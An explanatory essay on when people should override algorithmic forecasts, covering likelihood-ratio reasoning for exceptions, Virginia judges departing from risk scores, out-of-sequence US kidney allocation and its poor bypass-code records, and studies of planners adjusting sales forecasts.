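People do better when they really have information that the formula lacks. In one study that Dawes and colleagues cite, a critical care doctor who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than a scoring system did, but a later version of the system predicted survival better than doctors did. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment at an American car parts chain, where letting people adjust the forecasts used by the stock-ordering algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The adjustments helped most for high-margin products, where mistakes are expensive, and for products with a short sales history, where there is little data. Missing data seems to be a better guide to when people can help than their confidence is.

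### How much a fact must change the forecast

Most facts are weaker than a broken leg, so someone has to estimate how far they move the forecast. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times as common a fact is among cases with the outcome as among those without it. If a fact is true of 45% of applicants who finish and 20% of those who drop out, its ratio is 45/20, or 2.25.

To use the ratio, turn the forecast into odds by dividing the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't. Then

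new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The woman at 40% has odds of 0.40/0.60, or 0.667. The applicant at the cutoff has a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5. To match his odds, she needs a fact with a likelihood ratio of 1.5/0.667 = 2.25, and to make the exception worthwhile, she needs a little more.

A good interview impression falls well short of this. Suppose interviewers form a good impression of 60% of the people who go on to finish and 50% of those who don't. That difference is real, and an interviewer would see plenty of successes that seem to confirm her judgment. But the ratio is only 1.2, which raises the woman's odds to 0.8 and her chance to about 44%. The same impression would raise someone's chance to 60% only if her forecast were already about 56%.

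Five good impressions from one conversation may be worth little more than one, because such impressions are hardly ever independent. An interviewer who likes an applicant's questions, for example, will probably also see determination in her face. Even if the impressions that she was punctual, asked good questions and seemed determined each had a ratio of 1.2 and were independent among finishers and among dropouts, it would take five such impressions to exceed 2.25.

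Staff also have to account for the absence of a fact. If a good impression raises an applicant's chance, the lack of one must lower it. Here the ratio for *no* good impression is 40/50, or 0.8, which lowers an applicant's chance from 62% to about 57%. An interviewer who treats her impressions as evidence should therefore be as ready to move people down as up.

### Why the comparison needs people with the same score

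The likelihood ratio has to come from people with the same score. Otherwise it counts again what the model has already counted.

Suppose a college looks back at 1,000 trainees. The model had given half of them an 80% chance of finishing and the other half a 40% chance, and those percentages did finish. Interviewers had described 60% of the higher-rated group as confident, but only 20% of the lower-rated group. Within each group, confident trainees finished no more often than the rest.

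| Forecast | Finished | Finished and confident | Dropped out | Dropped out and confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 240 | 100 | 60 |
| 40% | 200 | 40 | 300 | 60 |
| Everyone | 600 | 280 | 400 | 120 |

Interviewers had called 47% of all finishers and 30% of all dropouts confident, a ratio of 1.56. Confidence was more common among finishers only because it goes with the grades or work history that earned them a high score. Suppose an interviewer finds a woman confident, and her score gives her a 40% chance of finishing. Applying the overall ratio would raise her chance to 51%, but it should stay at 40% because the ratio among people with her score is exactly 1.

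Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of an AI system's advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. Likewise, the value of a person's reason for overriding a ranking depends partly on how much it adds to the information the ranking already reflects. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists failed to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's predictions, and also gave the AI too little weight relative to themselves. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) attribute people's weak response to AI predictions more to overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI.

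A programme can get a rough figure from its own files, provided that staff noted the fact before they knew the outcome. It can take past applicants with forecasts of, say, 35% to 45%, and compare how often the fact appears among those who finished and those who didn't. (If the programme admitted few people with such low scores, it may have no outcomes to compare.)

Even a correct ratio can mislead if staff have checked the fact for only one of the two people. The 60% forecast for the applicant at place 300 averages over people the fact applies to and people it doesn't. If it applies to him too, and also multiplies the odds by 2.25 at his score, his chance rises to 77%, and the woman forecast at 40% is as far behind him in odds as she was before. Staff should ask him the same question before making the exception, which usually takes only a telephone call.

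### Claims that might be false

So far the staff member has known that the fact was true. Often an applicant has told her something that she can't confirm, for example that an employer has promised a job to anyone who completes the course. Suppose a true claim of this kind means a 90% chance of finishing, and a false one leaves the applicant at 40%. If a share *t* of such claims are true, the people making them finish at an average rate of

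0.90*t* + 0.40(1 − *t*).

An exception pays only when this is greater than the displaced applicant's 60%. Rearranging gives

*t* > (0.60 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.40.

So exceptions are worthwhile only if more than 40% of the claims are true. More generally, the break-even share of true claims is (*c* − *p*)/(*h* − *p*), where *c* is the displaced applicant's chance, *p* is the forecast for the person making the claim, and *h* is her chance if the claim is true. When *h* is no higher than *c*, the exception isn't worthwhile even if every claim is true.

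| Forecast for the applicant | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 60% | Share of claims that must be true, if a true one means 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 1.04 | 3% |
| 55% | 1.23 | 14% |
| 50% | 1.50 | 25% |
| 40% | 2.25 | 40% |
| 30% | 3.50 | 50% |
| 20% | 6.00 | 57% |

The rule is sensitive to how much a true claim raises an applicant's chance, which people tend to overestimate. If a promised job raises the chance from 40% to 75%, rather than to 90%, 57% of such claims must be true to justify an exception. The calculation is also slightly biased. The 40% forecast averages over applicants with and without a job offer, so those without one must be slightly below 40%. This difference is too small to matter when few applicants have offers.

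Checking a claim can make a large difference. Suppose 100 applicants with a predicted 40% chance of finishing make this claim over several years, and only 30 are telling the truth. If staff admit them all, 55 will finish, but 60 of the people they displace would have finished, so the programme loses five graduates. If staff ring the employers and admit only the 30 with real offers, 27 will finish in place of 18, a gain of nine.

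A programme that has never checked applicants' claims won't know what share of them are true, so it should verify a sample before acting on the rest. It should repeat the check now and then, because more applicants will mention a promised job once they learn that having one gets people in.

### Giving the algorithm a constant weight

Weighing an exception properly means keeping to the algorithm's forecast when you know nothing it doesn't already include, and moving far from it when you know something decisive. In experiments, people tend to do neither. They make their own prediction, look at the algorithm's, and average the two, giving the algorithm's about the same weight every time. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) call this *naïve advice-weighting* in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

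Suppose a staff member always averages the model's forecast with her own estimate. For one applicant, the model forecasts 40% and she guesses 60% from the same form, so she settles on 50%, although she has learned nothing that justifies changing the forecast. The next applicant also has a 40% forecast, but she has confirmed a fact that raises the correct figure to 90%. She settles on 65%, which is 25 points too low. She defers to the model too little in the first case and too much in the second, so a manager who told her to trust it more, or less, would fix one mistake and make the other worse.

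Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this online by asking participants to predict demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended toward a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. A second experiment tested *feature transparency*, which means telling people which inputs the algorithm uses, even if they can't see how it combines them. This cut error by 25%. People who know that the model already includes the form's question about working hours have less reason to adjust for working hours again. A third experiment also steered people away from averaging and toward using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which cut error by 34%.

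Participants in an online task about products have no friends to favor and no professional pride at stake, so the remedy might work less well in an admissions office. But it is easy to try. Staff need a list of the model's inputs beside the score, and a form with the question "What do you know that isn't on this list, and how far should it move the forecast?" instead of "What do you think her chances are?"

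*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a mathematical reason for wording the question that way. People are inconsistent, so if we ask them for a complete forecast, they make random errors in weighing facts the algorithm has already accounted for. Asking only for the adjustment avoids those errors.

### Young defendants in Virginia

These remedies assume that the person making the exception is trying to predict the same outcome as the model. Sometimes she isn't, and her overrides can then look like bad forecasts even when she knows the risk well.

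Virginia's courts are the best-studied case. In July 2002 they began using a risk score statewide for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who would otherwise face jail or prison. The state wanted to divert the quarter with the lowest risk of another felony conviction, usually to probation or a shorter jail term. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for factors such as age, employment and criminal record. If the total fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended "alternative punishment", but judges could ignore the recommendation.

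They often did. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted 44% of the defendants with low scores and 16% of those with high ones. Age made a large difference. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older ones. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the score counted it against them, while the judges seemed to count it in their favour. (Most of these cases ended in guilty pleas, so prosecutors had a large share in the decisions too.)

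An exception may be an act of mercy. Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the “black box”*, describes the dilemma with a 19-year-old whose friends have drawn her into stealing a car. Her age makes her less to blame but more likely to offend again. American law has long treated young people more gently because they are less to blame, and Stevenson and Doleac think judges who did the same were probably not just misjudging risk. Judges were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people, which would fit a concern about children left at home or crimes committed out of poverty.

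Alternatively, judges may have wanted to lock up the people most likely to reoffend and failed to realise how much age matters. They would not have learned otherwise from the paperwork, since even a judge who looked at the score found only a number of points, not how often people with that score reoffended. Judges elsewhere do seem to make mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it at their own discretion. But if some of those judges were sparing young defendants on purpose, their decisions would also look like mistakes by this measure.

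Stevenson and Doleac tried to separate the readings by building a second risk measure from criminal records and other data. If judges had departed from the official score because they saw risks in the file that it missed, their departures should have followed the second measure, but they didn't. That counts against the idea that judges were correcting the score from the records, but it can't show whether they knew something that no record contains, were being merciful, or were mistaken. The published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) describes the pattern as "suggestive of alternative objectives", which seems about right. I would claim only that mercy explains the pattern better and that error probably explains some of it.

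## Recording exceptions so that they can be checked

Stevenson and Doleac couldn't determine whether Virginia's judges were being merciful or making mistakes, partly because they had to infer the judges' reasons from the sentences years later. An institution can avoid this problem by having staff who make an exception write down, at the time, what they know and what they expect to happen. This record takes a few minutes per case, and nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

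### What a record should hold

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The ranking as it stood, with scores, inputs and the model's version | Working out the baseline after the model or the data have changed |
| Who gained a place and who lost one | Comparing their results, and seeing whether the same people keep gaining |
| The reason, as a fixed category and as a specific fact | Counting similar exceptions together, and checking the fact |
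| The evidence for the fact, and who checked it | Separating confirmed facts from claims |
| How far the fact should move the forecast | Testing whether the person was right, and by how much |
| Who made the decision, and who asked for it | Comparing people's results, and questioning them while they still remember |
| The time of the decision and the time of the entry | Showing that the reason came before the outcome |
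| Every later change, with the old entry kept | Seeing what staff believed at the time |

For the applicant who gave up her night job, a usable entry names her and the man at place 300 and gives their forecasts, 40% for her and 60% for him. It records that she left the job after sending in her form, that a colleague rang the employer to confirm this, and that the staff member now puts her chance at about 65%. An entry such as "Strong candidate, impressed at interview" would contain nothing to check, though it would be quicker to write.

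A *reason code* is a fixed category for the reason behind an exception. Codes make exceptions easy to count but leave out the details needed to check them, so the record should include both the code and the details. If staff make 20 exceptions at once, they can list the 20 people they admitted and the 20 who lost their places, without deciding who displaced whom. It also helps to log the requests that managers turned down, so that a reviewer can see whether a fact that got one applicant in was not enough for another.

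Recording reasons after the outcome is known can make a useless fact look predictive, even if nobody lies. Suppose half of the people who finish the course had a promised job, and so did half of the dropouts, so a promised job doesn't help predict who will finish. Staff fill in their reasons at the end of the year. They remember the promised job for every finisher who had one, but for only half of the dropouts who did. The promised job then appears in 50% of the finishers' files and 25% of the dropouts', a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise a 40% forecast of finishing to 57%.

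### The list for a donated kidney

The largest public example of poorly recorded exceptions comes from American organ transplants. A national body, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), sets the rules for sharing organs, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. When a donor dies, one of more than fifty organ procurement organisations recovers the organs and looks for recipients.

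A computer compares the donor with the waiting list and produces a *match run*, a list of possible recipients in order of priority. For kidneys, the order depends mainly on how long patients have waited, according to Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*. It also takes account of distance, gives children priority, and allows for patients whose immune systems make a match hard to find. The procurement organisation offers the kidney to each patient's hospital in turn, and the hospital can refuse on the patient's behalf.

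*Allocation out of sequence* overrides this list. The organisation stops working down the list and offers the kidney to a hospital it thinks will accept, and that hospital can then choose any of its patients to receive it. Yu (2026) points out in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* that the skipped hospitals may never learn that there was a kidney.

An organisation that skips patients has to believe that nobody will get the kidney if it keeps to the list. This claim differs from the ones in the training programme because the organisation doesn't have to believe that it can predict patients' survival better than the formula.

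The displaced case is also harder to identify. It is the first skipped patient whose hospital would have accepted the kidney, but nobody asked the hospitals. If all of them would have refused until the kidney was no longer usable, there is no displaced case, and the skip kept the kidney from being wasted.

### The argument that the organ would be wasted

A kidney lasts only a limited time outside the body, and each refusal uses up some of that time. *Fixing a Mismatch*, a defence of placing older kidneys with older patients nearby, argues that most surgeons would rather transplant such a kidney quickly than wait hours while distant hospitals turn it down. After such a delay, the kidney is often discarded or slow to start working. Critics of current practice accept part of this. Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon who worked on the paired-kidney study, said in the interview with Yu that there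 is very little debate about the need for some kind of rescue route.

Procurement organisations had other reasons to hurry, however. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* notes that researchers attribute the rise in skipping to two changes made at about the same time. A kidney allocation rule based on circles around the donor's hospital made placement more complicated, and new federal performance measures put pressure on organisations to get more of their organs transplanted. Under that pressure, an organisation gains from placing any kidney quickly, whether or not the kidney was at risk.

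The two official bodies disagreed about the law. A federal regulation lets a transplant programme give an organ to any medically suitable patient if the organ would otherwise go unused. In a February directive, HRSA (2025) said that this exception belongs to transplant hospitals that have received an organ, and does not allow procurement organisations to make offers out of order. Even a hospital can use it only when that particular organ would otherwise go to waste, and must report the circumstances each time. OPTN (2025) nevertheless cited the regulation in a letter of 3 June as a reason to think that some skipping was legitimate.

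Whatever the legal merits, that last requirement is sensible for any institution. The risk that some of these kidneys would be wasted is a reason to have a rule for exceptions, but anyone who wants to make an exception still needs evidence about the particular kidney.

### How quickly skipping grew

Hospitals transplanted 328 kidneys out of sequence in 2020 and 4,595 in 2024, according to yearly counts published by Yu and colleagues. The 2024 count is fourteen times the 2020 count and makes up 22.6% of that year's kidney transplants from deceased donors. Across all organs, 19% were transplanted out of sequence in 2024, about six times the share a few years earlier, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* in Becker's Hospital Review.

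Skipping also began much earlier in the list. Among all kidneys that hospitals transplanted out of sequence, the median place of the first skipped patient went from 466th in 2020 to 29th in 2024. The last column of the table covers only kidneys for which the donor's other kidney went to a patient in the proper order.

| Year | Kidneys transplanted out of sequence | Median place where skipping began, if the partner kidney went in order |
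|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 393 |
| 2021 | 789 | 66 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 46 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 27 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 28 |

The steepest fall came between 2020 and 2021, the year of the new kidney rule, so the rule may have contributed. But the number of skipped kidneys kept rising for years afterward.

Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, found that the share of livers allocated out of sequence rose from 5% in 2019 to 18% in 2024. The share ranged from 2% at one procurement organisation to 39% at another, with a median of 17%. Local habits probably explain much of this nearly twentyfold gap. Some organisations handle more difficult livers than others, but that is unlikely to account for a gap this large.

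### Whether skipping saved organs

Doctors have no complete measure of a kidney's quality, so a procurement organisation can always say that a kidney it placed out of sequence was worse than it looks in the data. Yu and colleagues therefore compared the two kidneys of a single donor, which share the donor's age and medical history. They found 4,313 donors between 2020 and 2024 with one kidney that went to a patient in the proper order and one that went out of sequence. Hospitals accepted the in-order kidneys at a median of place 9, so it's hard to argue that the donors' histories made the other kidneys impossible to place.

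Only 14% of the skipped kidneys went to the hospital that had just accepted the first kidney, which was the obvious choice if the worry was finding a willing hospital. The skipped kidneys also travelled further than their partners (a median of 164 nautical miles against 122) and spent longer in cold storage (24.1 hours against 19.4). Patient survival and kidney survival did not differ significantly between the two groups.

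These results are strong evidence against the idea that every skip saved a kidney from being discarded, but they can't show how many did. The study covers only transplanted kidneys, so it has no discarded ones to compare. A hospital may also be willing to risk one kidney from a doubtful donor but not two. Sometimes one of the pair is injured, which the national data don't record. In the published figures, 58% of the skipped kidneys were right kidneys, which hints that differences within a pair matter. If only the donor mattered, the split should have been about even.

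The survival comparison is less conclusive than it seems. If a skip really saved a kidney that would otherwise not have been transplanted, equal survival would be a success. Also, among recipients who had started dialysis, those who got kidneys out of sequence had spent a median of 2.7 years on it, against 4.7 for the others, and the researchers' adjusted comparison did not account for this difference.

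For livers, Henson and colleagues found no correlation between how often organisations skipped patients and how much use they got out of their donors. After adjustment, however, hospitals that took more livers out of sequence accepted a higher share of offers. This could mean that organisations send livers to hospitals that are willing to use them, or that hospitals accept more often when they can choose the patient. Either could be true even if all of those livers would have been transplanted anyway.

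HRSA's *Staying Compliant*, a notice to procurement organisations, points out that more organs went unused as skipping increased, and that organisations that skip more also tend to have more unused organs. We'd expect the opposite if skipping reduced waste. The correlation doesn't show that skipping causes waste, though, because an organisation with many fragile organs would have more skips and more waste even if each skip helped. On balance, the evidence doesn't support the claim that skipping reduces waste in general. To find out how often a skip saved an organ, we'd need to know why staff made each one, and the national records of those reasons are poor.

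### What went wrong with the records

Procurement staff enter a *bypass code* for each patient they skip. The OPTN letter of 3 June 2025 lists five codes that identify skipping and describes the faults of each.

| Code | Official reason | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 861 | Transport, distance or weather | Staff explain it in free text, which is hard to analyse, and organisations use it differently |
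| 862 | The organ needed urgent placement | The same |
| 863 | Staff were attempting a fast placement, for example because time in the operating room was short | Staff sometimes use it where 861 or 862 would fit better |
| 887 | A fast placement through the official software | The software enters it, so staff can't choose it |
| 799 | "Other, specify" | A catch-all that staff use with no consistent logic |

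In the kidney data that Yu and colleagues used, code 863 accounts for nearly 13.8 million of the skipped offers they identified, or about nine in ten. The code for urgency accounts for fewer than 4,000. Code 863 means only that staff passed over a patient to try to place the kidney faster. Anyone who wants to know why they were in a hurry has to read the free text.

Code 799 caused a different problem. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* reports a search of the free text under "other, specify" codes for notes that clearly described skipping. The search found 122 such transplants in 2021 and 430 in 2023, when they made up 12% of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants. Anyone who counted only codes 861 to 863 would have missed them. These kidneys were slightly better than the openly coded ones on the standard quality score, which is the opposite of what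 one would expect if staff were keeping the catch-all for the most awkward cases.

Some offers left no record in the official system. HRSA complained in its February directive that procurement staff appeared to be offering organs by text message and on personal mobile phones, where neither HRSA nor OPTN could audit the offers.

Staff also changed answers after entering them. On 2 December 2025, HRSA (2025) wrote to OPTN's president about a practice that Mid-America Transplant, a procurement organisation, had described. When a hospital accepts an organ for one patient and then decides to give it to another of its patients, who was only a backup, the procurement organisation usually changes the first patient's "yes" to a "no". Anyone who reads the list afterwards will wrongly think that the hospital refused the organ for the first patient and that the backup received a normal offer, and will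 find no record of the hospital's decision to switch patients.

Mid-America Transplant reported this itself, and HRSA accepted that the purpose was to speed up transplants. Staff can ruin a record without trying to hide anything. HRSA then looked at the raw data and found other odd changes, such as refusals changed to acceptances, and both refusals and acceptances changed to bypasses. The final version of each match run keeps only the latest answer for each patient, so researchers who work from it can't see that anything changed.

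Even an entry that nobody alters may be made late. According to HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report*, organisations have 30 days from the match run to report what happened to each offer, including the bypass codes, so they may enter the codes after everyone involved knows who received the organ.

### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

In its February 2025 directive, HRSA told OPTN to audit the "other, specify" codes, define what counts as an offer, and revise its refusal codes, which OPTN had updated only twice in 25 years. HRSA also wanted patients to be able to see how often organisations had skipped them.

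These efforts couldn't get far without agreement on what to count. In May, HRSA (2025) gave OPTN two weeks to propose a measurable definition of allocation out of sequence, and later extended the deadline by a week. OPTN had previously described it as an organ "offered, accepted, and transplanted" against the order of the list and contrary to policy. Its working group changed "and" to "or", which brings in failed attempts, such as a kidney that a hospital accepted out of order and then didn't transplant. Those failures are needed to measure how well a rescue route works, because records of completed transplants alone can't show how often attempts fail.

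To measure out-of-sequence cases, the group decided to count any case with one of the five bypass codes. Earlier researchers had counted "other, specify" only when the note contained words such as "expedited" or "open offer". The new rule will include some innocent cases, but staff can't avoid being counted by wording the note differently. When HRSA (2025) approved the definition on 6 June, it warned that practice was likely to shift and said OPTN should watch for skips the definition would miss. The definition would miss, for example, the altered answers that came to light that autumn, because changing a "yes" to a "no" doesn't create a bypass code.

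On 27 August 2025, HRSA launched a public dashboard showing that 15.2% of organ allocations in June had been out of sequence, compared with the 19% reported for 2024. At a committee meeting in September, HRSA staff described plans for a shared dataset that researchers could regenerate at any time by running the same code. According to the summary by OPTN (2025), they pointed out that defining such a dataset involves implicit decisions, and they asked the committee to review the code. Writing down the counting rule and having it reviewed is good practice for a small institution too, because without a written rule two people can count the same exceptions differently and not notice.

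The next steps were slower. In January 2026 the board discussed a draft that would require a valid offer to go through the official system, name the donor and the patient, and carry a time stamp (OPTN, 2026). By April the working group had finished defining an offer and drawn up criteria for kidneys that need a faster route. In its summary of the April meeting, OPTN (2026) reports that early data showed less skipping since 2025, which it attributes to closer oversight. It also reports that several parts of the work were still in development or on hold.

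The fall in skipping is encouraging, and it may mean that organisations are following the list more often. But they may instead be departing from it in ways that produce no bypass code. HRSA's warning is a reason to check for this before concluding that compliance has improved.

Much of the original problem remained late in 2026. Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, studied transplants at their own hospital, the University of Wisconsin, from 2021 to 2024, but had no standardised data on why procurement organisations had sent those kidneys out of sequence. A federal rule of 3 November kept the performance ratings that put pressure on procurement organisations. It also dropped a proposed definition of a "medically complex" organ for lack of agreement, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ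 Procurement Organization Rule* (2026). That definition was for quality reviews and would not have allowed anyone to skip patients, but the disagreement shows how hard it is to define which organs need special treatment.

### Signs that an exception has become a loophole

An exception becomes a loophole when people keep using it without the circumstances that justified it. Good records show this fairly early, though each of the signs below can have an innocent explanation.

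A growing share of reasons recorded under "other" is the easiest problem to spot. HRSA's May letter reports that "other, specify" codes went from about 10% of match runs at the start of 2021 to more than 30% a year later. Sometimes the list of codes is inadequate, and OPTN has asked for more specific ones. A manager can find out by reading fifty of the entries. If most fit an existing code, staff are avoiding it. If many give the same unlisted reason, it needs its own code. Seeing who uses the category also helps. Five procurement organisations made 66% of the transplants with skips hidden under "other" in 2023, so most of the rest managed largely without the category.

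Another sign is that exceptions start before any difficulty has arisen. By a common definition, a kidney isn't hard to place until it has passed about a hundred patients on the list. Yu and colleagues looked at kidneys for which organisations began skipping patients before that point. The earlier refusals were more often about the patient, such as her being medically unsuitable, and less often about the kidney. A refusal because of the patient is no evidence that the next patient's hospital will refuse too. Still, in 2024 a median of 10 hospitals had received offers before the skipping began, so organisations had usually made some effort, and experienced staff may recognise a doubtful kidney early. An institution can address this by stating in advance what must happen before anyone may make an exception, and recording whether it happened.

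Exceptions may keep benefiting the same groups of people. Patients who received a kidney out of sequence were more likely than those who received the partner kidney in the proper order to have private insurance (29% against 23%) and to get their transplant before ever needing dialysis (17% against 10%). They were less likely to be Black (32% against 40%). This can happen without anyone intending it whenever organisations pick a hospital and the hospital picks the patient.

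Hospitals can be regular beneficiaries as well. ConsultantLive's *Allocation Out of Sequence in Liver Transplantation Introduces Systematic Disparities in Access* describes a study in which 11 hospitals accounted for more than half of the cases where one hospital received a liver after another had been skipped. That is weak evidence of favouritism, because these were large hospitals and seven of them were also among those that organisations skipped most often. It is more useful to compare a hospital's share of the exceptions with its share of all organs, as HRSA now does every month for each procurement organisation. Its published sample describes an imaginary organisation that sends one hospital 2.7% of all its organs and 6.4% of those it allocates out of sequence. With 156 exceptions in the year, that hospital receives ten organs out of sequence where we'd expect about four. The difference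 is worth asking about, but it doesn't prove anything yet, because some hospital will always have the largest excess.

Exceptions deserve closer attention when those responsible for them have close ties to the beneficiary. HRSA's February directive mentions that members of OPTN's standards committee were concerned about the number of organs going out of sequence to a local hospital that had business ties to the procurement organisation's chief executive.

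Finally, staff might edit records afterwards. They need to be able to fix typing mistakes, but each correction should keep the original entry and include a name, a time and an explanation. Someone can then count the changes. If staff are fixing honest mistakes, some corrections should make a decision look more like an exception and others less, and most should come soon after the entry. If nearly all the changes make an exception look like an ordinary decision, or if they cluster just before an audit, they probably aren't fixing honest mistakes.

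### Why a good entry isn't proof of a good reason

Yu and colleagues found that in the refusals that came before the skipping, hospitals often cited something about the donor, even though another hospital had successfully transplanted that donor's other kidney. This made the researchers doubt whether the stated reasons were accurate. The hospitals may have been sincere, because some accept more risk than others. But a hospital with no surgeon free that night could have entered the same code, and nobody could tell the two cases apart from the file.

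Asking for longer explanations doesn't solve this. Once staff learn which reasons managers approve, they will give those reasons more often, and some will write them better than others, so a well-written explanation is only weak evidence of a good decision. Requiring an explanation is still useful, because a few people will realise they have no good reason and drop the request.

The harder case is a reason that is true and sincerely believed. Suppose a staff member likes an applicant at interview, wants to help her, and searches her file until he finds that she has left a night job. He confirms this and records it correctly, but he would never have looked for it in the file of someone he disliked. It may still be a good reason, and his motive doesn't change her chance of finishing.

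His manager can use the log to check his exceptions in two ways. She can look for other applicants near the cutoff who had also left night jobs, and ask why none of them got an exception. When the course ends, she can also count how many of the people he admitted for this reason finished. If he wrote down a 65% chance of finishing and only 40% did, over enough cases to rule out bad luck, then he was wrong about night jobs.

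## Testing past overrides when every outcome is known

A count of how one staff member's exceptions turned out means little without something to compare it with. The comparison is easiest when the outcome arrives whatever anyone decided. A shop finds out how much soup it sold whether or not a planner changed the forecast, and a probation service can find out whether a man reoffends whichever risk level an officer gave him. (In hiring and bail decisions, by contrast, nobody sees what the people turned down or locked up would have done.)

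Once every outcome is known, an institution that kept both the model's figure and the human's can compare their errors. This shows whether the overrides helped, but not whether the people making them knew something the model didn't, which requires a different kind of test.

### Two forecasts for every product

In many companies, software forecasts each product's sales from its past sales, and planners then raise or lower the forecast, perhaps because they know a promotion starts next month. Suppose the software forecasts 500 units, a planner raises this to 560, and the company sells 470. Her change increased the error from 30 units to 90.

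Changing a forecast reduces its error only if the change is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the original error. If someone changed forecasts at random, about half the changes would be in the wrong direction and some of the others would be too large, so more forecasts would get worse than better.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared the two sets of errors for more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies: a drug manufacturer, a food manufacturer, a manufacturer of cleaning products and a retailer. On average, the planners' changes improved accuracy at three of the four. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, separates the forecasts that planners raised from those they lowered. The table gives the average error as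 a percentage of actual sales, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasts that planners changed | Software's forecast | After the change | Repeating the last period's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% (20.2%) | 39.6% (17.6%) | 39.8% (25.8%) |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% (20.7%) | 26.6% (15.7%) | 41.4% (25.2%) |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% (21.2%) | 64.9% (43.2%) | 27.6% (20.9%) |
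| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% (25.0%) | 28.5% (20.9%) | 24.5% (14.7%) |

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that manufacturers' planners usually improved forecasts by lowering them but increased the average error when they raised them. The overall gain was only 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that it would have been over 20 points if the planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts, but that figure seems to be an average over the lowered forecasts alone. The gain is about nine points when averaged over every forecast the planners changed.

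The contrast between raising and lowering forecasts comes partly from how the researchers measured errors. A forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100% of sales, but one that is too high can be wrong by any amount, so a few failed promotions can dominate the average. Such cases barely affect the median, and by that measure raising forecasts helped the manufacturers a little, though lowering them still helped more.

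The manufacturers' planners had often picked the right products to change, but when they raised a forecast, they tended to raise it too far. In those cases, the software's figure had typically been 9.8% too low, and theirs was typically 9.4% too high. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

Larger changes were more often in the right direction. For upward changes at the manufacturers, planners got the direction right 74% of the time when the change was larger than the median and 55% when it was smaller. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need courage to make a large change, so they make one only when they have solid information, whereas they make many small changes just to show that they have been working. A success rate of 55% is barely better than tossing a coin, so a company could probably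 drop most of the small upward changes without losing anything.

When the retailer's planners lowered a forecast, they improved on the software, but repeating last week's sales would have been more accurate than either forecast. The planners needed no private information to beat the software, because recent sales records were enough. The manufacturers' planners were more impressive, since their lowered forecasts beat both the software and a forecast that repeated the previous month's sales.

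The retailer's raised forecasts had double the software's average error, but comparing them with sales was unfair. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock to hold, a quantity that sales would rarely exceed, so their forecasts were too high on purpose. Telling people to predict only sales may not fix this. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which forecasters still allowed for stock targets, even though they were clearly told to predict the most likely demand and were rewarded for accuracy.

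*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) found similar results in the largest collection of such data, about 147,000 forecasts pooled from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward changes, particularly large ones, usually improved it. Results varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues report that in a 2023 version of the work, the figure for improved accuracy ranged from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another, so a company can't assume that its own planners are near the middle.

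The planners improved the forecasts for just over half of the products, which is more than they would have improved by making random changes, so they were responding to something. But Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that the planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. The planners seemed to react more to irrelevant or uninformative cues. In a 2024 talk, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin said one possible prompt was a large error in the previous forecast, which the software already has in its data.

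### Raising people's risk levels

The same comparison works for risk levels, although it needs a different measure of error. In Ontario, assessors score offenders on the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario Revision and turn the total into a risk level, which they may override. Orton and colleagues (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory–Ontario Revision*, studied the records of 40,539 people. Assessors had overridden the level in 15.4% of cases, or about 6,200. Of those overrides, 94.1% raised the level and the rest, about 370, lowered it. In general, the adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

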